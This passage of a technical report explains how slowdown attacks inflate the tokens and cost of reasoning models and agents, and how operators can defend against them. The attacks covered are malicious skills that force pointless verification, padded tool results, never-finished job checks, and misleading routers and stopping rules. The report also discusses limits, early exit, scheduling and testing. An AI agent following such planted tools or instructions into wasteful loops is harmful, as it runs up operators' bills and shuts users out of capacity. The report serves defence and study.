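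Shortening each step didn't solve the problem. In a separate test with a general-purpose agent, Lee and colleagues suppressed words associated with hesitation, but the looping tools still raised DeepSeek-V3.2's token use 15-fold on competition mathematics. The extra tokens came from additional tool calls, which the method doesn't control.

The same approach works through skills, which are files of written instructions, often with a script, that show an agent how to do a task. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, installed a malicious skill in a real deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The skill put the agent through several rounds of pointless verification before returning the data the user wanted. These are the results at its most demanding setting:

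| Model | Input tokens, normal request | With the skill | Factor | Cost at list price |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.01 → $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

The models often wrote a short program to produce the long sequences that the skill required, so they generated little text themselves. Gemini, for example, output only 1,273 tokens. Most of the cost came from re-reading input. The listed costs ignore cache discounts, but about 95% of Claude's input in the attacked run came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, Claude's input cost rose about threefold instead of fivefold.

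### Text that stays in the conversation

A tool can increase an agent's token use even after the agent stops calling it, because the tool's results stay in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding 400 tokens of padding to document search results. When they padded only the first result, each of the next three model calls read about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions of this test.

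Their larger test covered 243 sessions and six families of models, with attacks that varied the size, timing and wording of the results. In the most extreme session, total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. But this ratio can be high without an attack. In the 40-step example above, the agent reads 820 times its first input, and after 100 steps the ratio is 5,050. It rises with every step and is highest when the first prompt is short.

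Attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and up to $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. However, only nine harmless sessions had prices, and they involved a different task. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions of exactly four turns, attacked sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more than harmless ones. The largest bills therefore depend on keeping the agent running for more turns.

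Deleting old results saves money but can break the task. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling them, using agents from two providers:

- **Keeping everything** cost 21–36% more than either alternative on tasks that didn't need the old text.
- **Deleting earlier results** left only 2 successes out of 12, with each provider, on tasks that needed them.
- **Replacing earlier results with short summaries of facts** gave 10 and 11 successes out of 12 on those same tasks. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls.

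### Conditions that never come true

An agent can also loop when every tool result is true. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies business services that charge a flat fee. The attacker, a customer, supplies a tool that reports whether a background job has finished, then asks the agent to confirm completion before it stops. If new data keeps arriving, the job stays unfinished and the agent keeps checking.

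In one case, the agent had to create a chat channel and post a message. It made 5 tool calls when the background job was complete and 42 when it wasn't, an 8.4-fold increase. Yu and colleagues then varied the conditions for a similar tool and request, with a limit of 40 model turns:

| Condition | Median tool calls | How the run ended |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| No new updates | 5 | Normally |
| Ten updates, then none | 37 | Normally |
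| Continuous updates | 40 | At the limit |
| Continuous updates, but the tool checks only the first version it saw | 22 | Normally |

Without the request to confirm completion, the agent never used the added tool. The last row suggests defining "finished" as of a fixed moment, so that later changes can't postpone it. Yu and colleagues simulated the background jobs, but an honest customer could easily make the same request while a real system was busy.

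The turn limit largely determined the multiplier. On the channel task, the attack raised Qwen3.8-27B's calls from 5 to 40 under the 40-turn limit and to 200 under a 200-turn limit. The attack appears five times as strong under the higher limit, although the agent behaves the same way under both.

### Comparing the multipliers

The studies count different things and compare them with different baselines, so their largest factors don't form a ranking:

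| Study | Largest factor | What it counts | Baseline |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Input tokens in a session | The first call of the same session |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens | The same requests with an honest tool |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Input and output tokens | The same problems without the looping tools |
| Yu and colleagues | 94 | Requests to connected applications | The same task without the added tool and request |
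| Dong and Lu | 16 | Input tokens | A comparable normal request |

As with attacks on single requests, a small baseline inflates the multiplier. Zhou and colleagues' 658-fold increase took one model from 87 output tokens to 57,255. Their smallest increase, 66-fold, took another model from 1,298 to 85,037, about 50% more than the first model's total.

Converting the figures to money changes the order again. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the extra output in the 658-fold case would cost $2.29, not counting the cost of re-reading it. In the 142-fold case, total usage rose from about 46,000 tokens to 6.5 million. If nearly all of these were uncached input tokens, the increase would cost about $52. An operator can compare attacks more reliably by how much money each adds to a completed task, using the same prices and limits for all.

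### Why a correct answer hides the waste

Checking an agent's final answer doesn't check the steps that led to it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models both followed the wasteful procedure and completed the task in 76–96% of cases. With non-malicious tools, they completed 84–100% of tasks. For one model, the rate was 19 percentage points lower under attack. An operator who investigated only failed tasks would still miss most of these attacks.

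Checks for harmful content also miss this waste, as they missed OverThink's planted text. Zhou and colleagues gave the complete record of each task to two models trained to identify unsafe material, and the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Each step looks like part of the tool's normal procedure. In Yu and colleagues' study, five tool scanners raised no alerts about 22 attack tools. Each tool did what its description said, and the waste came from combining it with the request.

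Dong and Lu point out that a chat window may show repeated tool calls, while a text interface that only summarises progress may hide them. A scheduled task may show the user nothing while it runs. An operator who tracks only output or reasoning tokens could also miss the waste, because text the agent re-reads counts as input.

A sudden fall in answer quality can also be a sign of a loop. In Lee and colleagues' general-purpose agent, accuracy on science questions stayed within about 10% of normal for most models while token use rose between 2.5 and 11 times. But on a set of programming problems, three models' accuracy fell below 10%.

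### What limits stop, and what they interrupt

Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the agent's software applies before each new model call. These are the middle settings:

| Limit | When it stops the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation size | More than 20,000 input tokens in one turn or 50,000 in a session |
| Sudden growth | One turn adds more than 10,000 tokens, or adds more than 2,000 and over three times the first prompt |
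| Tool use | More than 5 tool turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Spending | More than $0.10 |

Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks the researchers tried them on. The growth limit usually triggered first, often on the second turn. The attacks were recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the limits. The researchers also built seven sequences to test individual limits, including several that grew slowly enough to avoid the growth limit. Another limit stopped those, and none of the seven cost more than 10.5 cents.

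The limits also interrupted useful work. At its middle setting, the tool-use limit stopped all 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When Zhang and colleagues made that limit depend on how fast the conversation was growing, it stopped none of these tasks, but the spending limit still stopped seven.

A low spending limit can raise the average cost of each completed task. In another test, agents attempted 24 tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents per task and completed 13. Nine more were stopped after finishing nine of their ten stages. Under a second policy, which released up to 16 cents per task as the software confirmed progress, agents completed 22. Average spending per attempt rose from about 10 cents to 11, but spending per completed task fell from about 18 cents to 12. The higher limit may explain the whole improvement, because the researchers didn't test a 16-cent limit without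 the progress checks.

The tools that operators connect may not include such limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of 95 public MCP projects and found any of the four kinds of safeguard in only 17, and a limit on cost in only one. The maintainers of MCP's Python software told the researchers that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what goes back into the conversation.

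### An agent test

An operator can test for these problems with harmless substitutes for its own tools, on a separate account with a firm spending limit:

1. Choose tasks whose completion software or a person can check. Run each several times with the normal tools.
2. Record new and cached input tokens, output tokens, model calls, tool calls, time and total charges. Include failed attempts and paid services other than the model.
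3. Replace one tool with a faulty version and run the same tasks again, keeping the model, effort level and limits the same.
4. Record whether the agent completed the task, reported the problem or continued until a limit stopped it.
5. Divide all spending by the number of completed tasks, and compare the result with the normal runs.

Each substitute tests a different weakness:

| Substitute tool | What to look for |
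| --- | --- |
| Slow: returns the right result after a long delay | Duplicate calls, or a loss of cache discounts |
| Verbose: adds pages of harmless, irrelevant text to the right result | Extra input in every later call |
| Never finished: always reports that a job is still running | Repeated checks with no report to the user |
| Failing: returns the same error every time | Repeated attempts with no new information |
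| Finishes late: reports completion after ten checks | Giving up on a job that would have finished |

The last substitute helps catch fixes that make the agent quit too early. With the never-finished tool, the agent should check a few times, then report that the main task is done but the job is still running. If the agent has to wait, ordinary software can check the job and call the model again only when something changes.

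Running the never-finished test at two call limits shows whether the agent stops by itself. If it makes 40 calls under a limit of 40 and 200 under a limit of 200, only the limit is stopping it, but if it makes eight calls both times, it is stopping on its own.

The operator should look at the most expensive runs as well as the average. Suppose 99 tasks take 10 steps each and one takes 100, at the uncached prices in the first table. The long task costs $80.80, while the other 99 together cost $87.12. The long task almost doubles the total bill but doesn't change the median cost.

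Detecting rare loops takes many runs. If an agent completes 20 independent runs without looping, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a loop, spread over different tasks.

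## Choosing a reasoning budget

A larger reasoning budget uses more tokens, usually prevents some errors, and can make attacks either harder or easier. An operator can weigh these effects by putting a price on each and choosing the budget b with the lowest expected cost per request:

cost(b) = p × T(b) + E × e(b) + s × A × a(b)

The first term is the price per token, p, times the average number of tokens used, T(b). In the second, E is the loss from a wrong answer and e(b) is the error rate. In the third, s is the share of requests that contain an attack, A is the loss from a successful one, and a(b) is the attack success rate. If a successful attack also produces a wrong answer, the operator should count the loss from that answer only once. The budget, b, can be a token limit or an effort level, as long as the operator measures T, e and a at each setting.

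At $10 per million tokens, budgets of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens cost 1, 4 and 16 cents per request if every request uses its whole budget. If the error rates are 10%, 6% and 5% and each wrong answer costs $1, the average totals without attacks are 11, 10 and 21 cents per request, so the middle budget is cheapest. Moving from the middle budget to the largest adds 12 cents per request and prevents one error per hundred requests, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $12.

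Now suppose that 1% of requests contain an attack, and attacks succeed 40%, 20% and 10% of the time at the three budgets. The table gives the total cost per request in cents, with the cheapest budget in bold. The last two rows reverse the success rates, so attacks succeed more often as reasoning increases.

| Assumption | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| No attacks | 11 | **10** | 21 |
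| $50 per successful attack | 31 | **20** | 26 |
| $500 per successful attack | 211 | 110 | **71** |
| $50, success rises with reasoning | **16** | 20 | 41 |
| $500, success rises with reasoning | **61** | 110 | 221 |

The largest budget is the cheapest if reasoning protects the model and a successful attack costs more than $110. If reasoning instead makes the model easier to manipulate, the smallest budget is the cheapest at both prices. Published tests have found both effects, so an operator has to measure the attack success rate on its own service before changing the budget for security reasons.

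Few operators know what share of their requests carry an attack, but they need only a rough value for s × A. In this example, the largest budget is cheapest when that product exceeds $1.10 per request, whether the attacks are common and cheap or rare and expensive. The calculation is more useful for each kind of request than for the whole service. An assistant that reads web pages is much more exposed to planted instructions than one that reads only records written by staff, so the two may need different budgets.

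### Fixed limits and routing

A fixed limit is the simplest way to apply a budget. It works with any model and puts a firm ceiling on each request. But the limit is the same for easy and hard requests, and a request that reaches it may end without an answer.

Asking for brevity in the prompt is a poor substitute. Min and colleagues tested this on five sets of mathematics and science questions. When they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking a word budget, it used 56% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.3%. When they told an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to skip reasoning, its token use rose by 81% and its accuracy fell by half. It presumably reasoned in its answer instead.

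Routing means estimating how difficult a request is before the model starts, then choosing an effort level or a model to suit. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can use it because it needs only the request, not the reasoning trace. But the router has to decide when it has the least information.

In DyCon, Tu and colleagues avoid this by estimating difficulty again after every step. They measure difficulty by how much reasoning is still to come, and fitted a linear formula on 600 mathematics problems to predict this from the model's internal activity. When the formula rates a step as easy, DyCon makes words such as "wait" less probable. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this saved 16–39% of tokens across six sets of mathematics problems without lowering accuracy on any of them. One weakness is that the formula is fitted to the model's normal traces, so if the model habitually wastes tokens on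 a certain kind of easy problem, the formula will rate that kind as difficult.

### Early exit

Early exit means stopping the reasoning once a signal suggests that more will not change the answer. The idea is older than reasoning models. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes earlier neural networks that had classifiers attached to their intermediate layers, so that easy inputs could skip the remaining layers. In a reasoning model, the signal may come from the model's internal activity, its confidence, or agreement among trial answers. Unlike a fixed limit or a router, early exit adapts to each trace. But it requires control over generation, so in practice only those who run the model themselves can add it.

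PUMA, the method that Min and colleagues propose, combines several signals:

1. Split the reasoning into steps as the model writes it.
2. Use a small second model to compare the meaning of each step with the one before. If the similarity score exceeds 0.35, the step is probably repetitive, so mark it as a possible exit.
3. At a possible exit, make the model give a trial answer, and calculate its confidence from the probabilities p_i of the answer's n tokens: confidence = exp((1/n) × Σ log p_i).
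4. Continue to the next possible exit and take a second trial answer.
5. Stop if the first answer's confidence was above 0.98, the second answer is the same, and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03. Otherwise, carry on reasoning.
6. As a fallback after 50 steps, stop if several steps in a row are repetitive and the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

Across five models and five sets of questions, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with no loss of average accuracy. These are the averages for three of the models, alongside those of two simpler methods. One stops reasoning when consecutive trial answers agree, and the other, DEER, stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold.

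| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Full reasoning | 58.0% right | 64.3% right | 81.7% right |
| Agreement only | 35.1%, 82% fewer tokens | 21.9%, 84% fewer | 23.2%, 91% fewer |
| DEER | 57.9%, 22% fewer | 61.2%, 31% more | 81.3%, 22% fewer |
| PUMA | 60.2%, 36% fewer | 64.7%, 20% fewer | 82.5%, 28% fewer |

DEER could use more tokens than letting the model finish because the token counts include the trial answers. On graduate-level science questions, its repeated checks made the Nemotron model use about four times as many tokens as full reasoning. PUMA makes fewer checks because it asks for a trial answer only when the reasoning starts to repeat itself. When Min and colleagues removed that condition in tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, PUMA made 3.3 times as many checks and accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points.

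The averages make PUMA look slightly safer than it is. They weight each benchmark equally, and PUMA's gains came largely from the 2024 AIME, where one to three more right answers out of 30 can move the average. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, accuracy fell for all three models, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. The worst case was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on OlympiadBench, where PUMA saved 32% of tokens but lost 2.7 points. At $10 per million tokens, that saves 3.2 cents on a 10,000-token trace, so PUMA is worth using there only if a wrong answer costs less than about $1.17.

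Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, testing ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight sets of questions. They replayed the same stored traces for every method, so the differences came from the stopping rules and not from chance variation in the reasoning. No method was consistently best, and it was hard to balance accuracy against compute use with any of them, particularly on programming and factual questions.

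Nguyen and colleagues also found signs that models kept reasoning in their answers after a forced stop, which is another reason to compare total output. In some cases the answer was right but the shortened trace no longer properly justified it. This matters to operators who keep traces so that staff can check how the model reached a decision.

Fewer tokens also don't guarantee a faster response. Compared with full reasoning, PUMA made two models 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast, while DEER made both slower. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a predictor to detect when the final answer first appears, reports cutting response time by more than half.

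### Training for shorter reasoning

Training a model to reason more briefly removes the need to check on it while it runs. Lorup's Concise-9B, for example, used about a third fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy at its normal limit. However, it is hard to reward brevity without discouraging the model from making useful checks of its own work.

Lee, Dai and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for short right answers. Among several attempts at the same question, the shortest right answer received an extra 0.2 points, and a right answer twice as long received half of that. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 58.5% with the bonus, compared with 61.8% after the same training without it and 60.5% before training. Accuracy rose on another set of questions, so the average over four sets hardly changed. On the AIME problems, the model trained with the bonus had limited ability to recover from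 a wrong intermediate answer.

Choosing where to cut the training examples works better. Min and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on traces that ended where PUMA would have stopped. Its accuracy over three sets of questions rose from 63.0% to 66.9%, and it used 19% fewer tokens. The same training on traces cut at regular intervals lowered accuracy to 54.1%. Reinforcement learning from PUMA's exit points did best, with 67.0% accuracy and 35% fewer tokens, and the trained model no longer needed PUMA. These results come from one small model trained on mathematics, so an operator would have to repeat the test on its own tasks. An operator can also switch off a stopping rule at any time, but can't easily undo training for a single request that needs more thought.

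### How much each method could save

OTBench gives a way to compare three of these approaches on the same traces. For each one, Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible at every average token budget B:

F(B) = the highest average accuracy of any set of choices whose average token use is at most B

The resulting curve is called a frontier. The approaches differ in the choices they allow:

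| Approach | Choice | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Routing | Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Token caps | A separate cap for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | A separate stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | about 81% |

For a model that averages 8,000 reasoning tokens, matching full reasoning would take about 5,700 tokens with an ideal router, 2,800 with ideal caps and 1,100 with ideal early exit. This order follows from the definitions, because setting each cap to zero or very high does everything a router can, and early exit can reproduce any cap by choosing where to stop each trace.

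No real method can reach these frontiers, because Guan and colleagues used the measured accuracy at every stopping point to make each choice. Lucky trial answers also inflate the early-exit figures most, because early exit picks the best point in each trace separately. The figure for token caps is based on a different, perfectly chosen cap for every question, so an operator who sets one limit for the whole service shouldn't expect to match full reasoning with 35% of the tokens.

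Guan and colleagues then tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts how accurate a model will be with and without reasoning, Predictive Scheduling predicts a token budget for each question, and ThinkBrake stops reasoning when the end marker is nearly as probable as the most likely alternative. All three fell below their frontiers, even though the comparison left out the computation needed to produce their signals.

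The frontiers therefore show which approach has the most room to improve, but an operator still has to test actual methods. Routing may also do better on a real service than it did here, because most OTBench questions are hard enough to need reasoning, while a support assistant may receive many that don't.

### Average savings and the worst case

A method that lowers average token use may not shorten the longest traces. Early exit stops only the traces that settle on an answer. PUMA resumes reasoning whenever the trial answers disagree or have low confidence, and even its fallback doesn't stop a repetitive trace unless a trial answer has reached a confidence of 0.8.

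Suppose that 99 requests use 4,000 tokens each and one reaches the limit of 128,000. If early exit shortens the 99 by 30% but doesn't shorten the long one, average use falls from 5,240 tokens to 4,052. The long request still uses 128,000 tokens, plus any spent on checks, and its share of the total rises from 24% to 32%. An operator who plans capacity from the average would have no protection if long requests became more common.

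Some methods have a built-in stopping point, but it may not cover every case. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Think-with-Me, in which the model pauses at words such as "wait" while an outside evaluator decides whether it should continue. After a set number of pauses, the software forces an answer. Because the limit counts pauses, not tokens, a model stuck repeating digits might never reach it. On the 2024 AIME, with an 8,000-token window, Think-with-Me's reasoning was 81% shorter than QwQ-32B's and its accuracy was 7 percentage points higher. However, such a small window probably cut off many of QwQ-32B's traces, which would exaggerate Think-with-Me's advantage, and the evaluator, a 72-billion-parameter model, also uses compute.

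An operator needs a hard token limit alongside any method that saves tokens on average. The limit can be well above normal use because it only needs to stop the rare reasoning trace that the other method fails to stop.

### Misleading a router or a stopping rule

An attacker may have written the text that a router receives. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) points out that this makes the router a target separate from the models behind it, and reports that commercial routers can be misled too. The attacker may want to raise the operator's costs, or may be a customer who wants the best model at the price of a cheaper one.

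*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested three such attack methods on four routers. Against the two weakest routers, attackers with partial knowledge of the router moved requests to the stronger, more expensive model close to 90% of the time. Answer quality improved, so checking it wouldn't have revealed the attack.

The effect on costs depends on how much the router normally saves. Suppose it sends 90% of requests to a 1-cent setting and 10% to a 16-cent setting, for an average of 2.5 cents. If a tenth of the traffic comes from attackers who reach the expensive setting 90% of the time, the average rises to 3.7 cents, an increase of 48%. An attacker can also steer requests to a weaker model or less reasoning to lower the quality of the answers. Where short reasoning makes a model easier to manipulate, this would have the same effect as a think-less attack.

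*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing routing decisions on information the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account level, instead of letting a user's message loosen the router's rules. This is somewhat less precise, because two requests of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. The paper also warns that if a router learns from its own past traffic, an attacker who sends many queries could gradually bias later versions.

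Stopping rules have similar weaknesses, although the evidence is less direct. PUMA looks for repetition, but a planted side problem with many small steps would give the model something new to write each time. Contradictory facts could keep its trial answers from ever agreeing. In both cases the model would keep reasoning, and the rule would save nothing on the requests where savings were most needed. Text that confidently repeats a wrong answer might instead make two trial answers agree too soon.

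An operator can check for this by rerunning the harmless tests for side problems and missing facts, then comparing the share of tokens the method saves there with the share it saves on ordinary traffic. If it saves 30% on ordinary traffic and nothing on the tests, the operator should plan capacity as if the method weren't there.

### Whether falling prices make waste unimportant

If reasoning becomes cheap quickly enough, managing it may not be worth the effort. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score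 for $0.0004 per question.

At that rate, what a 16-cent budget buys now would cost 1.2 cents after a year. But the saving depends on switching to newer models and accepting the same score. The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 66% per quarter at first to 32% per quarter two years later.

Other measures show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. For a given level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, but the prices of models already on sale barely moved. The data on completed tasks did not establish any price decline, although Zhu notes that they cover too few models to test Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, accounting for the number of tokens used, while Zhu's main index covers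 both cheap and expensive models.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year, but finds that the average price buyers paid fell by only 17%. This suggests that buyers mostly used the improvement to get better models rather than to pay less.

Falling prices can also make longer reasoning the better choice. If tokens became 13 times cheaper in the example without attacks, the three budgets would cost 10.1, 6.3 and 6.2 cents per request. The largest budget would be the cheapest, so an operator who followed the formula would go from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, and the token bill would fall by a factor of about three instead of 13.

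Total use is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. These figures include training, so they don't measure the cost of reasoning alone, but they show that companies are spending more on computation even as it gets cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that as many as nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they used cheap models.

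When chips are scarce, wasted reasoning also takes up capacity that a provider could have used to serve other requests. This loss can remain large even as the price per token falls, so cheap tokens don't protect a service from slowdown attacks.

A lower price does not make a response arrive sooner, either. At 100 tokens per second, the three budgets take 10, 40 and 160 seconds. If each minute of waiting costs the operator 5 cents in lost customers or staff time, the delay adds 0.8, 3.3 and 13.3 cents. Even with tokens 13 times cheaper, the totals become 10.9, 9.6 and 19.6 cents, and the middle budget is cheapest again. Faster chips would reduce the delay, but an operator should use measured response times rather than assume they will fall along with prices.

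## Enforcing limits and spotting abuse

A reasoning budget chosen for normal traffic protects a service only if software enforces it. Some requests will run far past the budget because an attacker built them to, because a document misled the model, or because the question was hard. The operator often can't tell which. Five controls can act on such a request, in this order:

1. **Screening** decides whether the request gets in.
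2. **Scheduling** decides when it runs.
3. **A stopping rule** ends generation.
4. **An account limit** restricts what one customer can use.
5. **A task limit** restricts what an agent can use across many calls.

The later controls have more information to act on, but by then the service has also spent more compute.

### Limits before and after the work

In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues use "admission cap" for a limit on the work entering a resource-intensive stage and "emission cap" for a limit on the results it produces. An emission cap saves work in that stage only if the stage stops once it reaches the cap.

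The main example is software that detects objects in camera images. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and the next stage compares them to remove duplicates. One attack raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, and so the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. In a separate study, researchers set a detector to return at most 10 objects. Under four such attacks, this reduced the number returned from 152–300 to 6–8. However, the limit saved none of the comparison work, because the software applied it after comparing the boxes.

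A cap placed earlier can save a lot of time. In software that tracks objects across video frames, limiting how many objects entered the matching step cut its running time under attack from 139.9 milliseconds to 12.6.

For text generation, a limit on output tokens caps both the length of the answer and the computation used to generate it, because each token takes one step and generation ends at the limit. It doesn't limit the computation used to read the prompt. Other common limits save nothing. Software that trims an answer before displaying it acts after the model has generated the whole answer. A timeout that only stops waiting for a reply may leave the model generating, and a spending alert arrives after the money has been spent. An operator can test whether a limit saves computation by triggering it and checking whether the number of billed tokens falls.

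### Screening the input

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists rejecting inputs above a reasonable size as its first defence. This limits the cost of reading prompts but not the cost of the reasoning that follows. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang and colleagues report a 99-token input that produced 32,768 tokens of output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, that output would cost $1.31.

Content filters look for harmful meaning, which a contradictory arithmetic problem doesn't have. *OTora* (2026), a study of slowdown attacks on agents, notes that attackers can also make planted text relevant to the user's task. A filter strict enough to remove that text would also remove material the agent needs, as happened when researchers filtered OverThink's tailored text. Screening for difficulty doesn't solve the problem, because legitimate hard questions also produce long traces.

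If the filter is a reasoning model, attackers can slow it down too. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such filters generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long. One poisoned document could delay every agent that shared the filter. The filter therefore needs its own token limit, and the operator has to decide what happens when the filter reaches it. Blocking the request lets an attacker shut out legitimate material, while admitting it lets an attacker get past the filter.

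Filters that stop known attacks may also fail once attackers adapt. Researchers tested 12 ways of cleaning images in a system where a small model passes uncertain cases to a larger one, and attackers who accounted for the cleaning defeated all 12. The result comes from images, but it is a reason to distrust any filter tested only on old attacks.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on August 3. Unbounded consumption is now sixth, according to the trade publication SC Media. The security company Invicti says it was tenth in the previous edition, and that the new entry focuses on the gap between the attacker's cost and the victim's, and on the drain that reasoning models can cause. The category covers more than slowdown attacks, since the 2025 entry also included copying a model by training another on its outputs.

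### Scheduling by reputation

A scheduler can stop one customer's long requests from holding up everyone else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine this with a limit on output that depends on the customer's past behaviour:

1. Give each user a separate queue and a starting reputation score.
2. In each round, serve the users with the highest scores.
3. After each request, compare its running time, chip use, memory and length with those of ordinary requests.
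4. Raise the user's score if the request looks normal, and lower it sharply if the request was both expensive and unusual.
5. Let the scores of users who are waiting recover.

The software compares cost by treating running time, peak chip use and output length as a vector, r:

consumption index = ‖r for this request‖ / ‖r for the average ordinary request‖

A separate index measures how closely the request's overall pattern resembles ordinary traffic. The penalty for an unusual, expensive request is proportional to the consumption index. The score also sets the user's output limit:

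limit = minimum + (score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average output. If the average is 1,000 tokens and the maximum limit is 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a limit of 9,000. Past the limit, the software makes the end marker more probable, especially if the text is repetitive. This shortens the response without fixing its exact length.

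In a simulated attack, PD3F served nearly 500% more ordinary requests per second than a scheduler that ran requests in order of arrival, which is the source of the claim that it improves access capacity by up to 500%. The gain was about 200% over a scheduler that let users take turns, so an operator could get part of the benefit from a much simpler scheduler.

PD3F's other results were less impressive. Counting all requests, its throughput under attack was 2.6 times that of serving requests in arrival order on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 23% higher on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. With no attack, PD3F served 40% fewer requests per second than arrival order on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though it was faster on four of the other five models.

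None of the six models was a reasoning model. The three attacks used long prompts, strings of gibberish and poisoned training data, so the results don't show how well PD3F would handle a short, natural puzzle. PD3F also learns from completed requests, so an attacker's first request always runs before the score can fall.

In a survey that includes PD3F, Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to withstand a slowdown attacker who adapts to it. Against PD3F, such an attacker could try repeatedly opening new accounts, which start with a full score, or letting the scores of old ones recover. If the attacker plants a document instead, the score falls for the honest user whose request retrieves it.

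### Stopping generation

Only a hard token limit guarantees a maximum. A malicious customer may even be able to remove an instruction to be brief.

Most research on shorter reasoning has not considered attackers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, concludes that most available methods aim to save tokens on ordinary requests and only a small subset defends against deliberate waste. It found that defences designed for endless reasoning were scarce and those for agents were largely unexplored.

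The same group addressed reasoning models in September 2026 with RADAR, the system behind the experiment in which correcting abnormal attention made loops less common. Zhang and colleagues sort traces into four states:

| State | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answering | No rechecking |
| Effective reflection | One to five rechecks that make progress |
| Excessive reflection | More than five rechecks, with little new information |
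| Persistent looping | Repeated text that continues to the token limit |

RADAR predicts the state from how the model divides its attention between the request and its own output, how similarly it treats words that appear in both, and how much it has written. It makes a prediction each time the text doubles in length. If RADAR predicts excessive reflection or looping with more than 50% confidence, it shifts the model's attention towards the pattern in normal traces and lets the reasoning continue.

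RADAR's predictions were right 89.8% of the time on average, and they often came early. On questions with a missing fact, it reached 50% confidence that something was wrong after about 450 tokens, while repetition began after about 4,450. Waiting for 90% confidence would have delayed the warning to about 1,600 tokens. For another attack, RADAR reached 90% confidence only after repetition had begun.

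Intervening was less successful than predicting. The average reduction of 9.8 percentage points still left 27.2% of attacked requests looping, and reductions ranged from 16 points on two models to 2.4 on the newest Qwen model. On one model, Zhang and colleagues compared RADAR with two alternatives:

| Method | Attacked requests that looped | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
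| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer, which adjusts the model's internal activity | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking any repeated run of three tokens | 0.0% | 58.4% |

AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. Blocking repetition ended the loops but lowered accuracy by eight points, probably because normal reasoning has to repeat names, numbers and formulas. Blocking makes exact repetition impossible, so a loop rate of zero doesn't show that the responses became shorter.

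None of the attacks was designed to evade RADAR, and an attacker who knew how it worked might find text that keeps the model's attention looking normal. RADAR also needs access to the model's internals, so customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't add it. More than a quarter of attacked requests still looped despite RADAR, so anyone who uses it also needs a token limit.

### Limits on requests, users, tasks and money

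Each kind of limit leaves a gap that another has to cover:

| Limit | What it stops | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per request | One very long response | Many requests just under the limit |
| Per user | Repeated costly requests from one account | An attacker with many accounts |
| Per task | An agent looping over many calls | Many separate tasks, or programs left running |
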